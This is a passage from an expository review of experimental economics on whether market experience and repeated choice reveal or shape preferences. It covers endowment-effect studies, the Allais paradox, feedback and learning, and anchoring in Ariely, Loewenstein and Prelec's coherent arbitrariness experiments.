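For someone who would pay $10 for a stub and sell it for $30, the formula gives $13. It puts most of the weight on the buying price because buying prices differed least between experienced and inexperienced traders. But it assumes that experience would change an inexperienced person's prices by as much as the two groups' prices differed, and those figures come from a study in which people chose their own roles. It also treats the experienced traders' valuations as the true ones, as Plott would. List says much more research is needed before anyone adopts this approach.

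### What experienced traders may have learned

Economists disagree about how experience removes the reluctance to trade, if it does. It might teach people what they like, lead them to expect to trade, or make trading less frightening.

The simplest version of Plott's hypothesis is that people learn what they like. A beginner who has never tried either good might keep the one he has because he does not know whether the other would be better. In *An Experimental Investigation of the Impact of Experience on Loss Aversion*, Lindsay (2008) gave some participants experience of tasting, owning or choosing goods, then ran exchange tests with crisps and lemonade. An endowment effect remained, although it was weaker than in earlier studies. It was significantly stronger when people acquired their good in two steps instead of one, which suggests that how they came to own it also mattered. Uncertainty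 about taste cannot explain why sportscard dealers were unusually willing to swap mugs for chocolate.

The second explanation comes from Kőszegi and Rabin's *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences* (2006). They propose that people feel gains and losses relative to what they expected to have, which may differ from what they own. A dealer who expects to sell most of his stock would not feel the sale of a card as a loss.

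Suppose a woman owns a mug that would give her 10 units of enjoyment, and could swap it for chocolate that would give her 12. She also feels gains and losses relative to her expectations, and losses count twice as much as gains.

| | Value of keeping the mug | Value of swapping |
|---|---|---|
| She expects to keep the mug | 10 | 12 + 12 − 20 = 4 |
| She expects to swap | 10 + 10 − 24 = −4 | 12 |

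Whether she expects to keep the mug or swap it for chocolate, her expectation is self-fulfilling. Her past can therefore affect her choice by changing what she expects, without changing how much she enjoys mugs or chocolate, or how much she dislikes losses.

Expecting to trade can lead her to the worse choice. If the mug were worth 12 and the chocolate 10, she would still swap if she expected to, because swapping would give her 10 and keeping the mug only 12 + 12 − 20 = 4. On this account, experienced traders could trade too much, just as beginners trade too little. Clearly more than half of experienced traders should then swap in an exchange test, which could be checked with many more people than List's test had.

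*Randomizing Endowments* (2014) tested the theory by changing people's expectations directly. It varied the probability that participants would have to exchange their good whatever they chose. The theory predicts that people become more willing to exchange as that probability rises, because they can no longer expect to keep what they have. The 2014 version rejected this prediction, but the published version, which covers a series of experiments with 930 participants, reports "some tentative support" for the theory.

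Heffetz and List (2011), in *Is the Endowment Effect a Reference Effect?*, removed ownership from the test. They treated a mug and a pen identically except for how likely people thought they were to end up owning each. Expectations alone did not reproduce the endowment effect. This is evidence against expectations as the explanation for beginners' reluctance to sell, but the expectations in these experiments lasted only minutes. A dealer who has sold cards every weekend for ten years may have a much firmer expectation of trading.

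The third explanation is that beginners are wary of the trade itself. In *Reconsidering the Effect of Market Experience on the "Endowment Effect"*, Engelmann and Hollard (2010) distinguish "choice uncertainty", not knowing which good you would like better, from "trade uncertainty", not knowing what might go wrong in a trade. A beginner may worry about being cheated or looking foolish, and he can avoid both by keeping what he has.

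Engelmann and Hollard had people practise exchanging goods before an exchange test. One group could choose whether to trade during practice, while the other had to give up their goods in a series of exchanges. The group that could choose still showed an endowment effect in the test, but the group that had to trade did not. Both groups had practice with goods, so the difference is hard to explain by better knowledge of their own tastes.

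This result may also explain why people learn so slowly in ordinary markets. Someone who fears trading avoids it and never finds out that most trades go well. Another person with the same fear might lose it after a friend pushes him into a few exchanges. Early experience could therefore create a lasting difference in how the two trade, even if they like the same things.

Forced trading might work in other ways, though. After several compulsory exchanges, people may expect to trade again, as in Kőszegi and Rabin's theory, or they may think the experimenter wants them to. List found that people in the field needed more experience than this laboratory study suggests. He suggests this is because a laboratory task focuses people's attention on one thing, whereas a card show has many distractions.

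Tong and colleagues (2016), in *Trading experience modulates anterior insula to reduce the endowment effect*, compared brain activity in experienced and inexperienced traders. Experienced traders showed less activity in the right anterior insula when selling, but no difference in two regions that researchers associate with reward and value. The insula is active in many unpleasant situations, including the anticipation of losses. Tong and colleagues also gave inexperienced people incentives to trade and obtained similar results. They concluded that trading probably reduces the endowment effect by weakening the negative feelings that come with selling.

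The comparison between experienced and inexperienced traders has the same selection problem as List's early studies, since people who dislike selling are less likely to become traders. Giving people incentives to trade provides better evidence that experience affects the response. But the insula responds to many things besides fear and pain, so less activity there does not show which feeling changed. At best, the results favour the view that experience makes selling less unpleasant over the view that it teaches people how much they value the goods.

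Psychologists have also suggested that people overestimate how much a loss will hurt. If so, a trader who sells a favourite card and feels fine has discovered something about herself, much as Plott supposed. But perhaps the first few sales did hurt and she got used to it, in which case experience changed her feelings rather than correcting her forecast of them. An experimenter could test this by asking new traders to predict how they will feel after a sale, then asking how they feel after their first and fiftieth sales. If the first sale already hurts less than they predicted, their forecast was wrong, but if only the fiftieth does, trading has changed how they feel.

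Experienced traders could trade at a rate of one half because each has a stable ranking of the two goods, or because they swap without caring much which one they get. Repeating the exchange test with the same goods, but starting each trader with the other one, would help distinguish these possibilities. Traders with a stable ranking would usually end up with the same good both times, whereas traders who swapped at random would do so only half the time.

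### When experienced people do no better

Dealers who readily swap can still be inconsistent in other ways. In *Preference Reversals of a Different Kind*, List (2002) sold sets of baseball cards. One set contained ten cards in good condition, and another contained the same ten plus three in poorer condition. People who saw both sets offered more for the set of thirteen, as one would expect, since they could throw the extra cards away. But people who saw only one set, including professional dealers, offered more for the ten cards than for the thirteen.

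A likely explanation is that people judge a set by the average quality of its cards when they have nothing to compare it with. Ordinary trading does little to correct this. A dealer who offers too little for thirteen cards may miss a good purchase, but she does not see what she would have offered for the best ten alone. The study shows that years of experience with these goods were not enough to remove the inconsistency. It can't show whether experience reduced it, because nobody tested these dealers before they became dealers.

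In another study, professionals were more susceptible to an anomaly than students. Haigh and List (2005), in *Do Professional Traders Exhibit Myopic Loss Aversion?*, compared students with traders from the Chicago Board of Trade. Participants decided how much to stake on a repeated bet with a two-thirds chance of losing the stake and a one-third chance of winning two and a half times as much. For each dollar staked, the average gain is

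⅓ × $2.50 − ⅔ × $1 ≈ $0.17.

Some people set their stakes and saw the results one round at a time, while others did so for three rounds at once. Someone who dislikes losses may treat these cases differently. Suppose a man counts each dollar lost as one and a half dollars. A $1 bet on one round is worth ⅓ × 2.5 − ⅔ × 1.5, or about −0.17, to him, so he refuses it. If he looks only at the total over three rounds, he loses overall only if he loses every round, which has a probability of 8 in 27. Larger gains now offset some of his losses, and the three rounds together are worth about +0.06 to him, so he accepts. Economists call this "myopic loss aversion", because people who look at results too closely turn down bets that they would accept as a series.

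Both the traders and the students staked more when they saw results less often, but the difference was larger among the traders. Perhaps work on a trading floor, where prices change every few seconds, trains people to react to each gain and loss. Or people who react that way may be more likely to become traders. The traders also differed from the students in age, income and much else, so the comparison doesn't show whether trading made them more short-sighted. The result is still evidence against the idea that people in demanding markets will generally be free of such anomalies.

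Later evidence suggests that this effect also occurs outside the laboratory. Larson, List and Metcalfe (2016), in *Can Myopic Loss Aversion Explain the Equity Premium Puzzle?*, randomly varied how often professional traders received price information. Traders who received it infrequently invested 33 per cent more in risky assets. Because of the randomization, this is good evidence that frequent information made experienced traders more cautious. It does not show that their experience caused this caution, since everyone in the study was already a professional.

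In his 2011 paper, List says that other researchers have broadly replicated his findings on experience. However, several of the studies he cites concern different anomalies, such as investors' tendency to hold on to losing shares and sell winning ones. Most also compare people who chose how much to trade. The studies support an association between experience and fewer anomalies more strongly than they support a causal effect of experience.

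Among the Hadza, a hunter-gatherer people of northern Tanzania, those with more exposure to markets showed a stronger endowment effect. In *Evolutionary Origins of the Endowment Effect*, Apicella and colleagues (2014) gave 91 Hadza exchange tests using biscuits and lighters. In isolated camps, 53 per cent of participants swapped the item they had received, compared with 25 per cent in camps with more exposure to markets and modern society.

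The Hadza did not choose their camps at random, and people who care more about possessions may have moved closer to the markets. The camps also differed in more than trade. Those with more outside contact dealt more with tourists, for example, while isolated Hadza own little and share much of what they have, which could make them less attached to any one object. Occasional contact with a market is also very different from making several trades a month at a card show.

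Even so, the result makes it harder to treat attachment to possessions as an error all beginners make. The isolated Hadza had the least market experience of anyone in these studies, yet their trading rate was as close to one half as that of List's dealers. If living near markets did cause the difference, experience can create the reluctance to trade as well as remove it. Researchers would then need to explain both how List's occasional collectors became reluctant and how his dealers lost that reluctance.

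## Repeating risky choices, with and without seeing the outcomes

A trader learns many things over years at card shows, so it is hard to say which of them changed her choices. Gambles for money are simpler to study because an experimenter can state every prize and probability, let people choose many times, and decide whether they see the outcomes. Most of these experiments test whether practice brings people closer to expected utility theory, which is a stricter standard than having a preference ordering.

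### Expected utility and independence

Because expected utility theory ranks gambles by their average utility, it implies a condition called independence. Suppose someone prefers gamble p to gamble q. If an experimenter mixes each of them with the same third gamble r, in the same proportion, the preference should stay the same:

if p ≻ q, then αp + (1 − α)r ≻ αq + (1 − α)r, for any α between 0 and 1.

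Imagine a woman who can have £20 for certain or an 80 per cent chance of £30. She takes the £20. She then chooses between a 25 per cent chance of £20 and a 20 per cent chance of £30, and this time she goes for the £30. Many people choose this way, but it violates independence. The second pair is the same as the first with an extra hurdle: a 75 per cent chance of getting nothing whatever she picks, and a 25 per cent chance of getting what she would have picked before. In symbols, with u(0) = 0, taking the certain £20 means that

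u(20) > 0.80 u(30).

Dividing both sides by four gives 0.25 u(20) > 0.20 u(30), so she should prefer the 25 per cent chance of £20. Economists call this the common-ratio version of the Allais paradox, because the two winning chances have the same ratio in both pairs.

Unlike Tom with his fruit, this woman may well have a preference ordering. She could rank the certain £20 first, then the 80 per cent chance of £30, then the 20 per cent chance of £30, and the 25 per cent chance of £20 last. That ranking is complete and transitive, but expected utility theory doesn't allow it. Economists have used Plott's hypothesis to defend both expected utility theory and the claim that people have preference orderings, so experiments can support the hypothesis for one and not the other.

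One explanation of her choices is probability weighting, as in Kahneman and Tversky's theory. People typically give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. Suppose she treats 80 per cent as 0.60, 25 per cent as 0.29 and 20 per cent as 0.26, and gives certainty its full weight of 1. Her choices then depend on the ratio of her utility from £30 to her utility from £20. The table shows what would happen if practice made her weights match the actual probabilities without changing her utilities.

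| Utility of £30 divided by utility of £20 | Choices with distorted weights | Choices with accurate weights |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.12 | £20 in both pairs | £20 in both pairs |
| 1.12 to 1.25 | Certain £20, then the chance of £30 | £20 in both pairs |
| 1.25 to 1.67 | Certain £20, then the chance of £30 | £30 in both pairs |
| Above 1.67 | £30 in both pairs | £30 in both pairs |

Two people who start with the same Allais pattern can therefore correct it in opposite directions, and both may be right to do so. If experience works this way, it leads each person to a single pattern of choices, determined by utilities they already had, which would be discovery in Plott's sense.

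### What there is to learn

When an experimenter has stated the odds honestly, watching a gamble play out adds no information about them. An 80 per cent chance of winning is still 80 per cent after two losses. A perfectly rational chooser would ignore the results, so if seeing them changes people's choices, it must do so in some other way. It may give people a feel for how often an 80 per cent chance fails, show them how much they mind when it does, or keep them paying attention.

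Repeating choices without seeing the outcomes can still reduce careless mistakes, as people get used to the task. Experimenters can also prompt people to reflect, for instance by showing them two of their choices side by side and explaining why they are inconsistent. This gives people a reason to change their choices, but also a strong hint about what the experimenter considers sensible.

Feedback also matters for path-dependence because one person may see a run of wins and another a run of losses by chance, even if they make identical choices. Without feedback, everyone who repeats a choice has much the same experience.

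### One real task per person

When every participant chooses from both pairs, one choice may affect the other. Someone who has just chosen a safe option may choose safely again out of habit, or take a risk for variety. If the experimenter pays for one randomly chosen decision, participants may also treat the session as a single large gamble. People who are still working out what they want should be especially prone to such effects, so a defender of Plott's hypothesis can use these effects to explain apparent violations of independence.

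Cubitt and colleagues worked out which of these confounding effects to expect if the hypothesis were true. They argued for a design in which each person faces only one distinct task for real. One randomly chosen group might choose between the certain £20 and the 80 per cent chance of £30, while another group faces the scaled-down pair. If everyone satisfies independence and nobody makes a mistake, about the same share of each group should choose the £20 option. They reviewed tests of expected utility theory that had used this design and found the same violations as in other studies. They concluded that the hypothesis gives no good reason to doubt these violations are real.

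Slips make such comparisons harder to interpret. Scaling down the odds also scales down the difference in expected utility, so people have less at stake in the second pair and probably choose more carelessly. Suppose 80 per cent of people truly prefer the £20 option in both pairs, but they slip 5 per cent of the time in the first pair and 25 per cent of the time in the second. Then 77 per cent will choose the £20 option in the first group and only 65 per cent in the second, even though everyone's preferences satisfy independence. But as with preference reversals, carelessness alone could not make most of one group choose the £20 option and most of the other choose the £30 option.

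The design also gives people less practice, so a defender could reply that making one real choice does not provide the trial and error that Binmore considered necessary. The results are therefore strong evidence against the view that cluttered experiments cause violations of independence, but weaker evidence against the view that these violations fade with repetition.

### Thinking again and seeing what happens

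*Learning in the Allais Paradox* (van de Kuilen and Wakker, 2006) reports the first experiment on learning in the Allais paradox by itself, although many earlier experiments had studied the paradox or learning separately. People chose between a safer and a riskier gamble in fifteen common-ratio problems, with feedback for one group and none for the other. Choices converged to expected utility in the feedback group, which could learn from both thought and experience, but less so in the other group, which could learn only from thought.

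Van de Kuilen and Wakker took this as evidence that irrationalities like the Allais paradox are less pronounced than economists often think. They made this conclusion conditional on the view that genuine preferences should be measured with proper learning and incentives. A critic could accept the results but reject that view. If a woman chooses differently after seeing the outcomes of fifteen gambles than she did before seeing any, her later choices may be better informed, or they may reflect the influence of those particular outcomes.

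One of the pair later studied probability weighting in an experiment with 62 people. Participants made repeated choices, and the decision weights of those who saw the result immediately after each choice moved significantly towards the stated probabilities. The weights of those who did not see each result immediately showed no such movement. This is close to what the discovered preference hypothesis predicts, and it suggests a mechanism for the earlier result. But the sample was small for two conditions, and failing to find a change in one condition is weaker evidence than showing that the two conditions differ.

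Thought alone was more effective at reducing inconsistent choices in a study by Birnbaum and Schmidt (2015), *The Impact of Learning by Thought on Violations of Independence and Coalescing*. People faced the same choice problems in several rounds, and violations of both independence and coalescing became less common in later rounds. Coalescing is the principle that splitting the chance of a prize into separate entries should make no difference. For example, a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of £50 on a red ticket and a 10 per cent chance of £50 on a blue ticket is the same as one with a 20 per cent chance of £50. Valuing them differently is a plainer mistake than violating independence, because it gives two values to one gamble. Birnbaum and Schmidt regard their results as evidence for expected utility theory combined with the discovered preference hypothesis.

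The studies therefore disagree about how much people can learn without seeing outcomes, perhaps partly because they measured different things. Birnbaum and Schmidt also found that people contradicted themselves less in later rounds. If people slip less, violations become rarer even if nobody has learned to follow independence. Someone whose preferences satisfy independence but who slips in 20 per cent of choices will violate it in 2 × 0.20 × 0.80, or 32 per cent, of problem pairs. If practice halves her slips, the rate falls to 18 per cent. Her decision weights, however, could stay just as distorted even if her slips disappeared.

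Feedback might also lead people to consider their total winnings instead of each choice separately. If all fifteen rounds count towards the payment, always taking an 80 per cent chance of £30 has about an 84 per cent chance of earning more than always taking a certain £20, and about a 10 per cent chance of earning the same. A cautious woman who sees her winnings add up may therefore take the gamble every time. Her choices would look like those of someone with accurate decision weights, but she might still prefer the certain £20 if she could play only once.

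### Seventy-five choices without feedback

The most detailed evidence on repetition alone comes from Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025), in *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*. They recruited 308 people in Britain and Germany and combined seven lotteries into fifteen menus of two, three or four. Everyone saw each menu five times. Participants got no feedback until the end, when the experimenters drew one of the 75 decisions and played out the chosen lottery.

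To test independence, the experimenters used a pair of lotteries with the same average payoff of £12 (or €12):

- a 30 per cent chance of £10 and a 45 per cent chance of £20, or else nothing
- a 40 per cent chance of £9 and a 35 per cent chance of £24, or else nothing.

Another menu contained the same two lotteries with every chance of winning halved. Neither menu offers a certain prize, so the problem is less striking than the usual Allais examples, and the right answer is harder to guess.

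The table compares choices the first and last time people saw the fifteen menus.

| Share of the 308 participants | First round | Fifth round |
|---|---|---|
| Choices fit a preference ordering | 34% | 57.5% |
| Choices also fit expected utility theory | 24% | 40% |
| Violated transitivity | 25% | 12% |
| Violated independence | 32% | 25% |
| Chose a lottery that was worse in every respect | 7% | 3% |
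| Declined to choose from at least one menu | 16% | 15% |

People also became faster, averaging 21 seconds per decision in the first round and 8 in the last. In the last round, 78.5 per cent of participants were at most one decision away from an ordering. Simulated random choosers rarely came that close, so random choice can't account for these figures.

Practice clearly helped, but more with transitivity than with independence. Violations of transitivity halved, whereas violations of independence fell by less than a quarter, and the evidence for that fall was weak (p = 0.06). A drop in slips from 20 to 15 per cent would be enough to produce that fall. Practice also raised the number of people whose choices fitted an ordering from 106 in the first round to 177 in the fifth, but the share of them who also satisfied expected utility theory stayed at about 70 per cent (74 people in the first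 round and 123 in the fifth).

How often participants refused to choose hardly changed either. They could postpone a decision, but lost 50 pence or 50 cents if that menu was later drawn for payment, so each postponement cost less than a penny on average. They postponed most often with the halved lotteries, which had awkward probabilities like 17.5 per cent, and 20 people postponed that decision all five times. Some of them may have found the arithmetic tedious. But if practice were revealing a complete ranking, one would expect people to postpone less as they got to know the lotteries, and they did not.

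Dohmen and Gerasimou also found that people who scored higher on a cognitive ability test tended to choose more consistently, though the correlation was small. Those who became consistent during the experiment scored higher than those who never did.

### Indifference or error

A man who picks one lottery on Monday and another on Tuesday may not have contradicted himself, because he may like them equally. Economists have long known that indifference could explain some apparent inconsistency, but they have also worried that it could be used to excuse almost any inconsistent choice.

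To find out how far indifference explains the inconsistent choices, Dohmen and Gerasimou pooled each person's five choices from each menu and treated every lottery the person had picked from it as equally good. If someone chose lottery A three times and lottery B twice, both counted as best in that menu. Dohmen and Gerasimou then checked whether the person's fifteen pooled answers, one per menu, fitted a ranking with ties.

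Requiring a person's pooled choices to fit a ranking is still a demanding test. Suppose a woman sometimes picks A and sometimes B when they are the only options, but always picks A when C is also available. Her choices from the first menu suggest that she likes A and B equally, while her choices from the second suggest that she prefers A, so no ranking fits her pooled choices.

Allowing for ties in people's rankings raised the number of participants who were consistent across all 75 decisions from 34 to 80, out of 308. The number who were consistent with expected utility theory throughout rose from 32 to 53. Indifference therefore accounts for a good deal of the apparent inconsistency, but even with ties, about three-quarters of participants had no single ranking that fitted all their choices.

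Indifference and learning can both explain why someone switches between options. If someone chooses B at first and A in every later round, pooling all their choices makes them look indifferent when they may have corrected a mistake. Dohmen and Gerasimou therefore pooled the first two rounds and the last two separately. The number of people whose choices fitted a preference ordering rose from 86 to 135, while the number of those who needed ties in their ordering went from 29 to 27. The improvement occurred almost entirely among people with strict rankings, so indifference does not explain it.

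At the end of the experiment, participants who had chosen differently from the same pair in the first and fifth rounds saw that pair again. The experimenters asked which lottery they now preferred, without telling them which one they had chosen in each round. In 71 per cent of the 494 cases, people named the lottery they had chosen in the fifth round, and in 25.5 per cent the one they had chosen in the first. In the rest, they said they didn't know.

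Dohmen and Gerasimou read this as a sign that people had been learning their preferences. That fits the data, and in the few cases where one lottery was plainly better, most people did end up naming it. But people would also name their latest choice if they just remembered it. The figures could also arise if preferences never changed and people made fewer mistakes over time. If everyone chose the wrong lottery by mistake in 20 per cent of first-round choices and 10 per cent of fifth-round choices, then whenever the two choices differed, the last would match the true preference 69 per cent of the time. Preferences formed during the session would also produce this pattern. Asking the question a week later would at least reduce the role of memory.

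Dohmen and Gerasimou changed their paper's title to *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* when they revised it in December 2025. The main findings are the same, but the new abstract says people converge to consistent behaviour, while the earlier one said they learn it. The new wording suits the evidence better because it leaves open whether people already had a preference to discover.

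### How feedback can create the opposite distortion

People who read that a prize has a 5 per cent chance tend to act as if the chance were higher, while people who learn the odds by drawing outcomes from the gamble tend to act as if it were lower. Psychologists call this difference the description-experience gap.

Part of the gap comes from small samples. If people each draw ten times from a gamble with a 5 per cent chance of a large prize, about 60 per cent of them (0.95¹⁰) will never see the prize. The other 40 per cent will see it at least once, which makes it look at least twice as likely as it is. The average impression is accurate, but most people come away thinking that the prize is rarer than it is, even though they have judged what they saw correctly.

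An experimenter can remove this part of the gap by giving one person a written description of the frequencies that another person saw. If the first person saw a prize once in twenty draws, the second reads that it has a 5 per cent chance. Both have the same information, so sampling error cannot explain any remaining difference between their choices. Alternatively, everyone can draw every ticket from a box that contains exactly the right proportions. These experiments generally find that sampling error explains much of the gap, but often not all of it.

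Memory may explain some of the rest. Someone who has watched a gamble a thousand times has a very good sample, but if she relies on only the last five results, there is a 77 per cent chance that they don't include an event that has a 5 per cent chance of occurring each time. She will usually underweight that event, and more feedback won't help, because each new result replaces the oldest of the five.

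A learner like this need not approach expected utility theory. Suppose a man sees the results of both options in every round, remembers only the latest, and picks whichever paid more, tossing a coin if they paid the same. Given a choice between £20 for certain and an 80 per cent chance of £30, he takes the gamble 80 per cent of the time. In the scaled-down pair, both options pay nothing in 60 per cent of rounds, so he often tosses the coin and chooses the chance of £30 only half the time. The usual Allais pattern is to play safe in the first pair and take the risk in the second. He instead takes the risk more often in the first pair, and more rounds would not change this.

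*A model of discrete choice based on reinforcement learning under short-term memory* (2019) reaches the same conclusion for a more general learner. In this model, the value of an option does not rise in proportion to the probabilities of its prizes, so combining each of two lotteries with an 80 per cent chance of nothing can change which one the learner prefers. Zagonari, however, in *Learning and dynamic choices under uncertainty*, derives conditions under which facing the same choice repeatedly leads a person who weighs up regret and rejoicing to expected utility. Whether practice leads people to expected utility thus depends on how they learn as well as on how long they practise.

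This raises a doubt about the finding that feedback brings decision weights closer to the stated probabilities. Imagine someone who treats a stated 5 per cent chance as 12 per cent. After some rounds in which the prize never comes up, she gives equal weight to that 12 per cent and to the zero she has observed, so she acts as if the chance were 6 per cent. This is almost right, but only because her overweighting of the stated chance and the lack of wins in her sample nearly cancel out. If she later gives her experience four-fifths of the weight, the figure drops to 2.4 per cent. As in the repeated auctions where a new kind of preference reversal replaced the old one, an experimenter who stopped when the figure was 6 per cent would wrongly conclude that the person had learned the correct weight.

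### One ordering or several

Even if people's choices came to fit expected utility theory perfectly, the theory would not determine which preferences they ended up with. It restricts the form of a person's preference ordering but allows any attitude to risk. For example, someone who always takes the £20 option and someone who always takes the £30 option both satisfy independence.

People's choices can also become more consistent while their preferences change. In *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025), people made 22 rounds of risky decisions. The researchers scored their consistency on a scale where 1 means that the choices perfectly fit some ranking of the options. A score of 0.97 means, roughly, that the conflicts would disappear if each budget were 3 per cent smaller. The average score rose from 0.967 in the first half to 0.981 in the second. But people's choices revealed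 different preferences in the two halves, and this shift made them look less consistent over the whole experiment.

Dohmen and Gerasimou's data show a similar pattern. Of the 81 people whose choices fitted a strict ordering in both the first and second rounds, only 42 had the same ordering both times. Of the 141 whose choices fitted one in both the fourth and fifth rounds, 99 had the same ordering both times. Orderings were becoming more stable, but about three in ten of these 141 people still changed from one consistent ordering to another.

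The people who satisfied expected utility theory in the last round ended up with broadly similar rankings. Three orderings, which differed only in how they placed the middle three lotteries, could account for 69 of the 123. Some agreement was to be expected, because anyone who likes money should rank certain lotteries above others. The agreement is also weak evidence about path-dependence, because the participants had very similar histories. Everyone saw the first fifteen menus in the same order, and nobody saw any results.

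People who see the outcomes of their choices have different experiences, even if they start with the same preferences. Suppose a hundred people with the same Allais pattern each watch the 80 per cent chance of £30 play out once, and about twenty see it fail. If those twenty become cautious and choose the £20 option in both pairs from then on, while the other eighty choose the £30 option in both, everyone ends up satisfying independence. An experimenter who counted violations would conclude that experience had removed the inconsistency entirely, but twenty people would now have a different attitude to risk from the rest because of one unlucky draw.

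The outcomes of the gambles are random, so researchers could look for this with the existing kind of experiment by comparing the final choices of people who saw many wins with those of people who saw few. If experience only uncovers existing preferences, the two groups should end up taking risks equally often. Van de Kuilen and Wakker's published data can't be used for this comparison because they include each participant's treatment, gender and fifteen choices, but not the outcomes that the feedback group saw.

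When people don't see outcomes, researchers have to randomise something else, such as people's first choices. *Does choice change preferences?* describes a way to do this with real money. The experimenter randomly pairs a lottery with one that is obviously better or obviously worse. This in effect decides whether the person chooses the first lottery, without revealing anything about their taste for risk. If choosing a lottery makes people more likely to choose it again, repetition can make them more consistent by leading them to repeat choices that were originally determined by chance.

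## First prices, first choices and the preferences built on them

Chance can influence the first price a person names as well as the first lottery they choose. If they then price everything else to fit that price, their valuations can be consistent even though chance set their overall level. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, deliberately produced such valuations by having people consider an irrelevant number, which psychologists call an anchor, before naming a price.

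### Pricing an unpleasant sound

In one of their six experiments, 90 students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology listened to a high-pitched sound through headphones. Each student then turned the first three digits of their social security number into a sum of money, so that 678 became $6.78. They said whether, hypothetically, they would listen for another five minutes in return for that sum.

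The students then named the smallest payment they would accept to hear the sound for 100, 300 or 600 seconds, one length at a time. After each answer, a computer drew a random price. If that price was higher than the student's figure, the student heard the sound and received the computer's price. Otherwise, the student heard nothing and earned nothing. A student's figure affected whether they listened but not how much they were paid for it, so they had no reason to exaggerate.

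Students with numbers below the median asked for $3.55 on average, while those with numbers above it asked for $5.76. Both groups asked for more when the sound was longer, so one student's prices would not have looked odd on their own.

The order of the sounds mattered too. Some students priced the shortest first and others the longest.

| Length of sound | Average price, shortest first | Average price, longest first |
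|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | $3.78 | $2.01 |
| 300 seconds | $5.56 | $3.65 |
| 600 seconds | $7.15 | $5.16 |

The two groups' first prices, $3.78 and $5.16, were fairly close, although one sound lasted six times as long as the other. The students then sensibly adjusted their prices up or down from there, so the groups' prices for the same five minutes of noise differed by almost $2.

Ariely and colleagues explain this by proposing that people know a good's worth to them only to within a range, an idea Isoni and colleagues later used. If a woman values an ordinary bottle of wine at anything from $5 to $30, she could reasonably accept or refuse it at $25. Once she accepts, she has to value a better bottle at more than $25. Someone who remembers all her earlier choices and respects transitivity will never produce a cycle like Tom's. But her choices fit an ordering because she made the later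 ones agree with the earlier ones, so their consistency isn't evidence that she had the ordering beforehand.

We can write such a person's price for a sound of length d as

price(d) = L × f(d),

where L is a level that depends on the accident and f describes how the price rises with length. In another experiment, with 132 people and anchors of 10 or 50 cents, the ratios between people's prices for long and short sounds were about the same whichever anchor they had seen. An economist could therefore study either group and estimate f correctly, but would get a different L from each.

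Sugden imagines two of the students: Alan, who asks for $3.55, and Betty, who asks for $5.76 because her social security number is higher. He considers their valuations "arational" rather than irrational. If reason does not determine which figure is right, it is hard to see how either student has broken a rule of reason. They still lack considered preferences in his sense, because a different but equally irrelevant cue would have changed their valuations.

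### Nine rounds and an auction

In each of nine rounds, people in the experiment with 10-cent and 50-cent anchors named the price they wanted for listening to a sound, and they heard it whenever the random price exceeded their own. Across all rounds, they asked for an average of 40 cents after the low anchor and 60 cents after the high one. Prices fell a little in both groups, but the gap between them did not narrow significantly.

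People with the high anchor asked for more money, so they heard fewer sounds, an average of 2.8 compared with 4.5 for those with the low anchor. Someone who asks too much for an unpleasant task has fewer chances to find out that it isn't so bad. This probably mattered little here, because everyone had heard a sample at the start, but it could matter more with a job or a long journey.

Next, 53 students bid against one another in eight groups, after considering an anchor of either 10 cents or $1. In each round, the three lowest bidders heard the sound and were paid the fourth-lowest bid. For 30 seconds of sound, the average bid was 38 cents in the low-anchor groups and $1.32 in the high-anchor groups. Over nine rounds, bids became more alike within each group, but the low-anchor and high-anchor groups did not converge. Tufano later found the same pattern with vinegar, and shaping would explain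 it.

The difference is large, but the statistical test treats the 53 students as independent, and they saw one another's bids on a board after every round. The true sample size is therefore closer to eight, the number of groups, than to 53. Everyone in a group had considered the same anchor. If half of them had considered 10 cents and the other half $1, the same process might have pulled them all towards one price. The gap between low-anchor and high-anchor students would then have disappeared, even though the price they settled on could still have been arbitrary.

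Later anchors seem to affect prices less than the first. In another experiment, 44 students priced three different sounds, with anchors of 10, 50 and 90 cents in rising or falling order. By the third sound, everyone had considered the same three sums, and the students who started low had just considered the highest. They still asked for less than those who started high, 45 cents against 63. But the gap had shrunk from 39 cents after the first sound to 18 after the third, and three rounds are too few to show whether it would have disappeared.

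### Consistency within a narrow range

After pricing the sounds, the 90 students ranked five minutes of the sound among ten other annoyances, such as missing a bus or having a blood test. The sound's place in this ranking did not depend on their social security numbers. A defender of Plott's hypothesis could therefore argue that the students knew how much they disliked the sound and that only the conversion into dollars was arbitrary.

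But Ariely and colleagues found a similar effect without money. They asked 59 people to choose between listening to the sound and drinking a mixture of vinegar and Gatorade, a sports drink. To avoid the drink, people who had first considered one minute of sound would listen for up to 82 seconds on average, while those who had first considered three minutes would listen for up to 162 seconds. They too behaved sensibly within the task, listening longer to avoid a larger drink.

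An anchor can create an inconsistency if it changes some comparisons and not others. For example, two hypothetical people, Alan and Betty, might both find a blood test worse than five minutes of the sound, and both accept a test for $5. Alan asks $3.55 for the sound, which agrees with his ranking. Betty asks $5.76, more than she wants for the blood test, even though she dislikes the test more. This is a preference reversal, and she would not have made it if her anchor, her social security number, had been lower. Coherent arbitrariness therefore gives people path-dependent valuations that are consistent within one kind of good, but not necessarily a consistent ranking of everything they price.

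### How large is the effect?

The best-known result comes from an experiment with six ordinary products and a class of 55 business students. Students whose social security numbers were in the highest fifth would pay an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, while those in the lowest fifth would pay only $16. Depending on the product, the top fifth bid 2 to 3.5 times as much as the bottom fifth.

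Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, tried to reproduce the anchoring effect in the laboratory with random numbers from a computer. When 79 students named selling prices for six products, the correlation between number and price ranged from −0.11 to 0.21, compared with 0.32 to 0.52 in the original study. When 78 students named buying prices, the correlations were all close to zero. They found no anchoring for lotteries. They consider the effect small but still think it is real, partly because students with the highest numbers in the selling experiment asked more for every product than those with the lowest.

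They changed several things at once, including the products and the source of the numbers. In an earlier study by other researchers, a third of participants thought an anchor from their social security number was informative. Some of the original students may also have treated the number as a hint. Students would be less likely to do that with a number they had just seen a computer generate.

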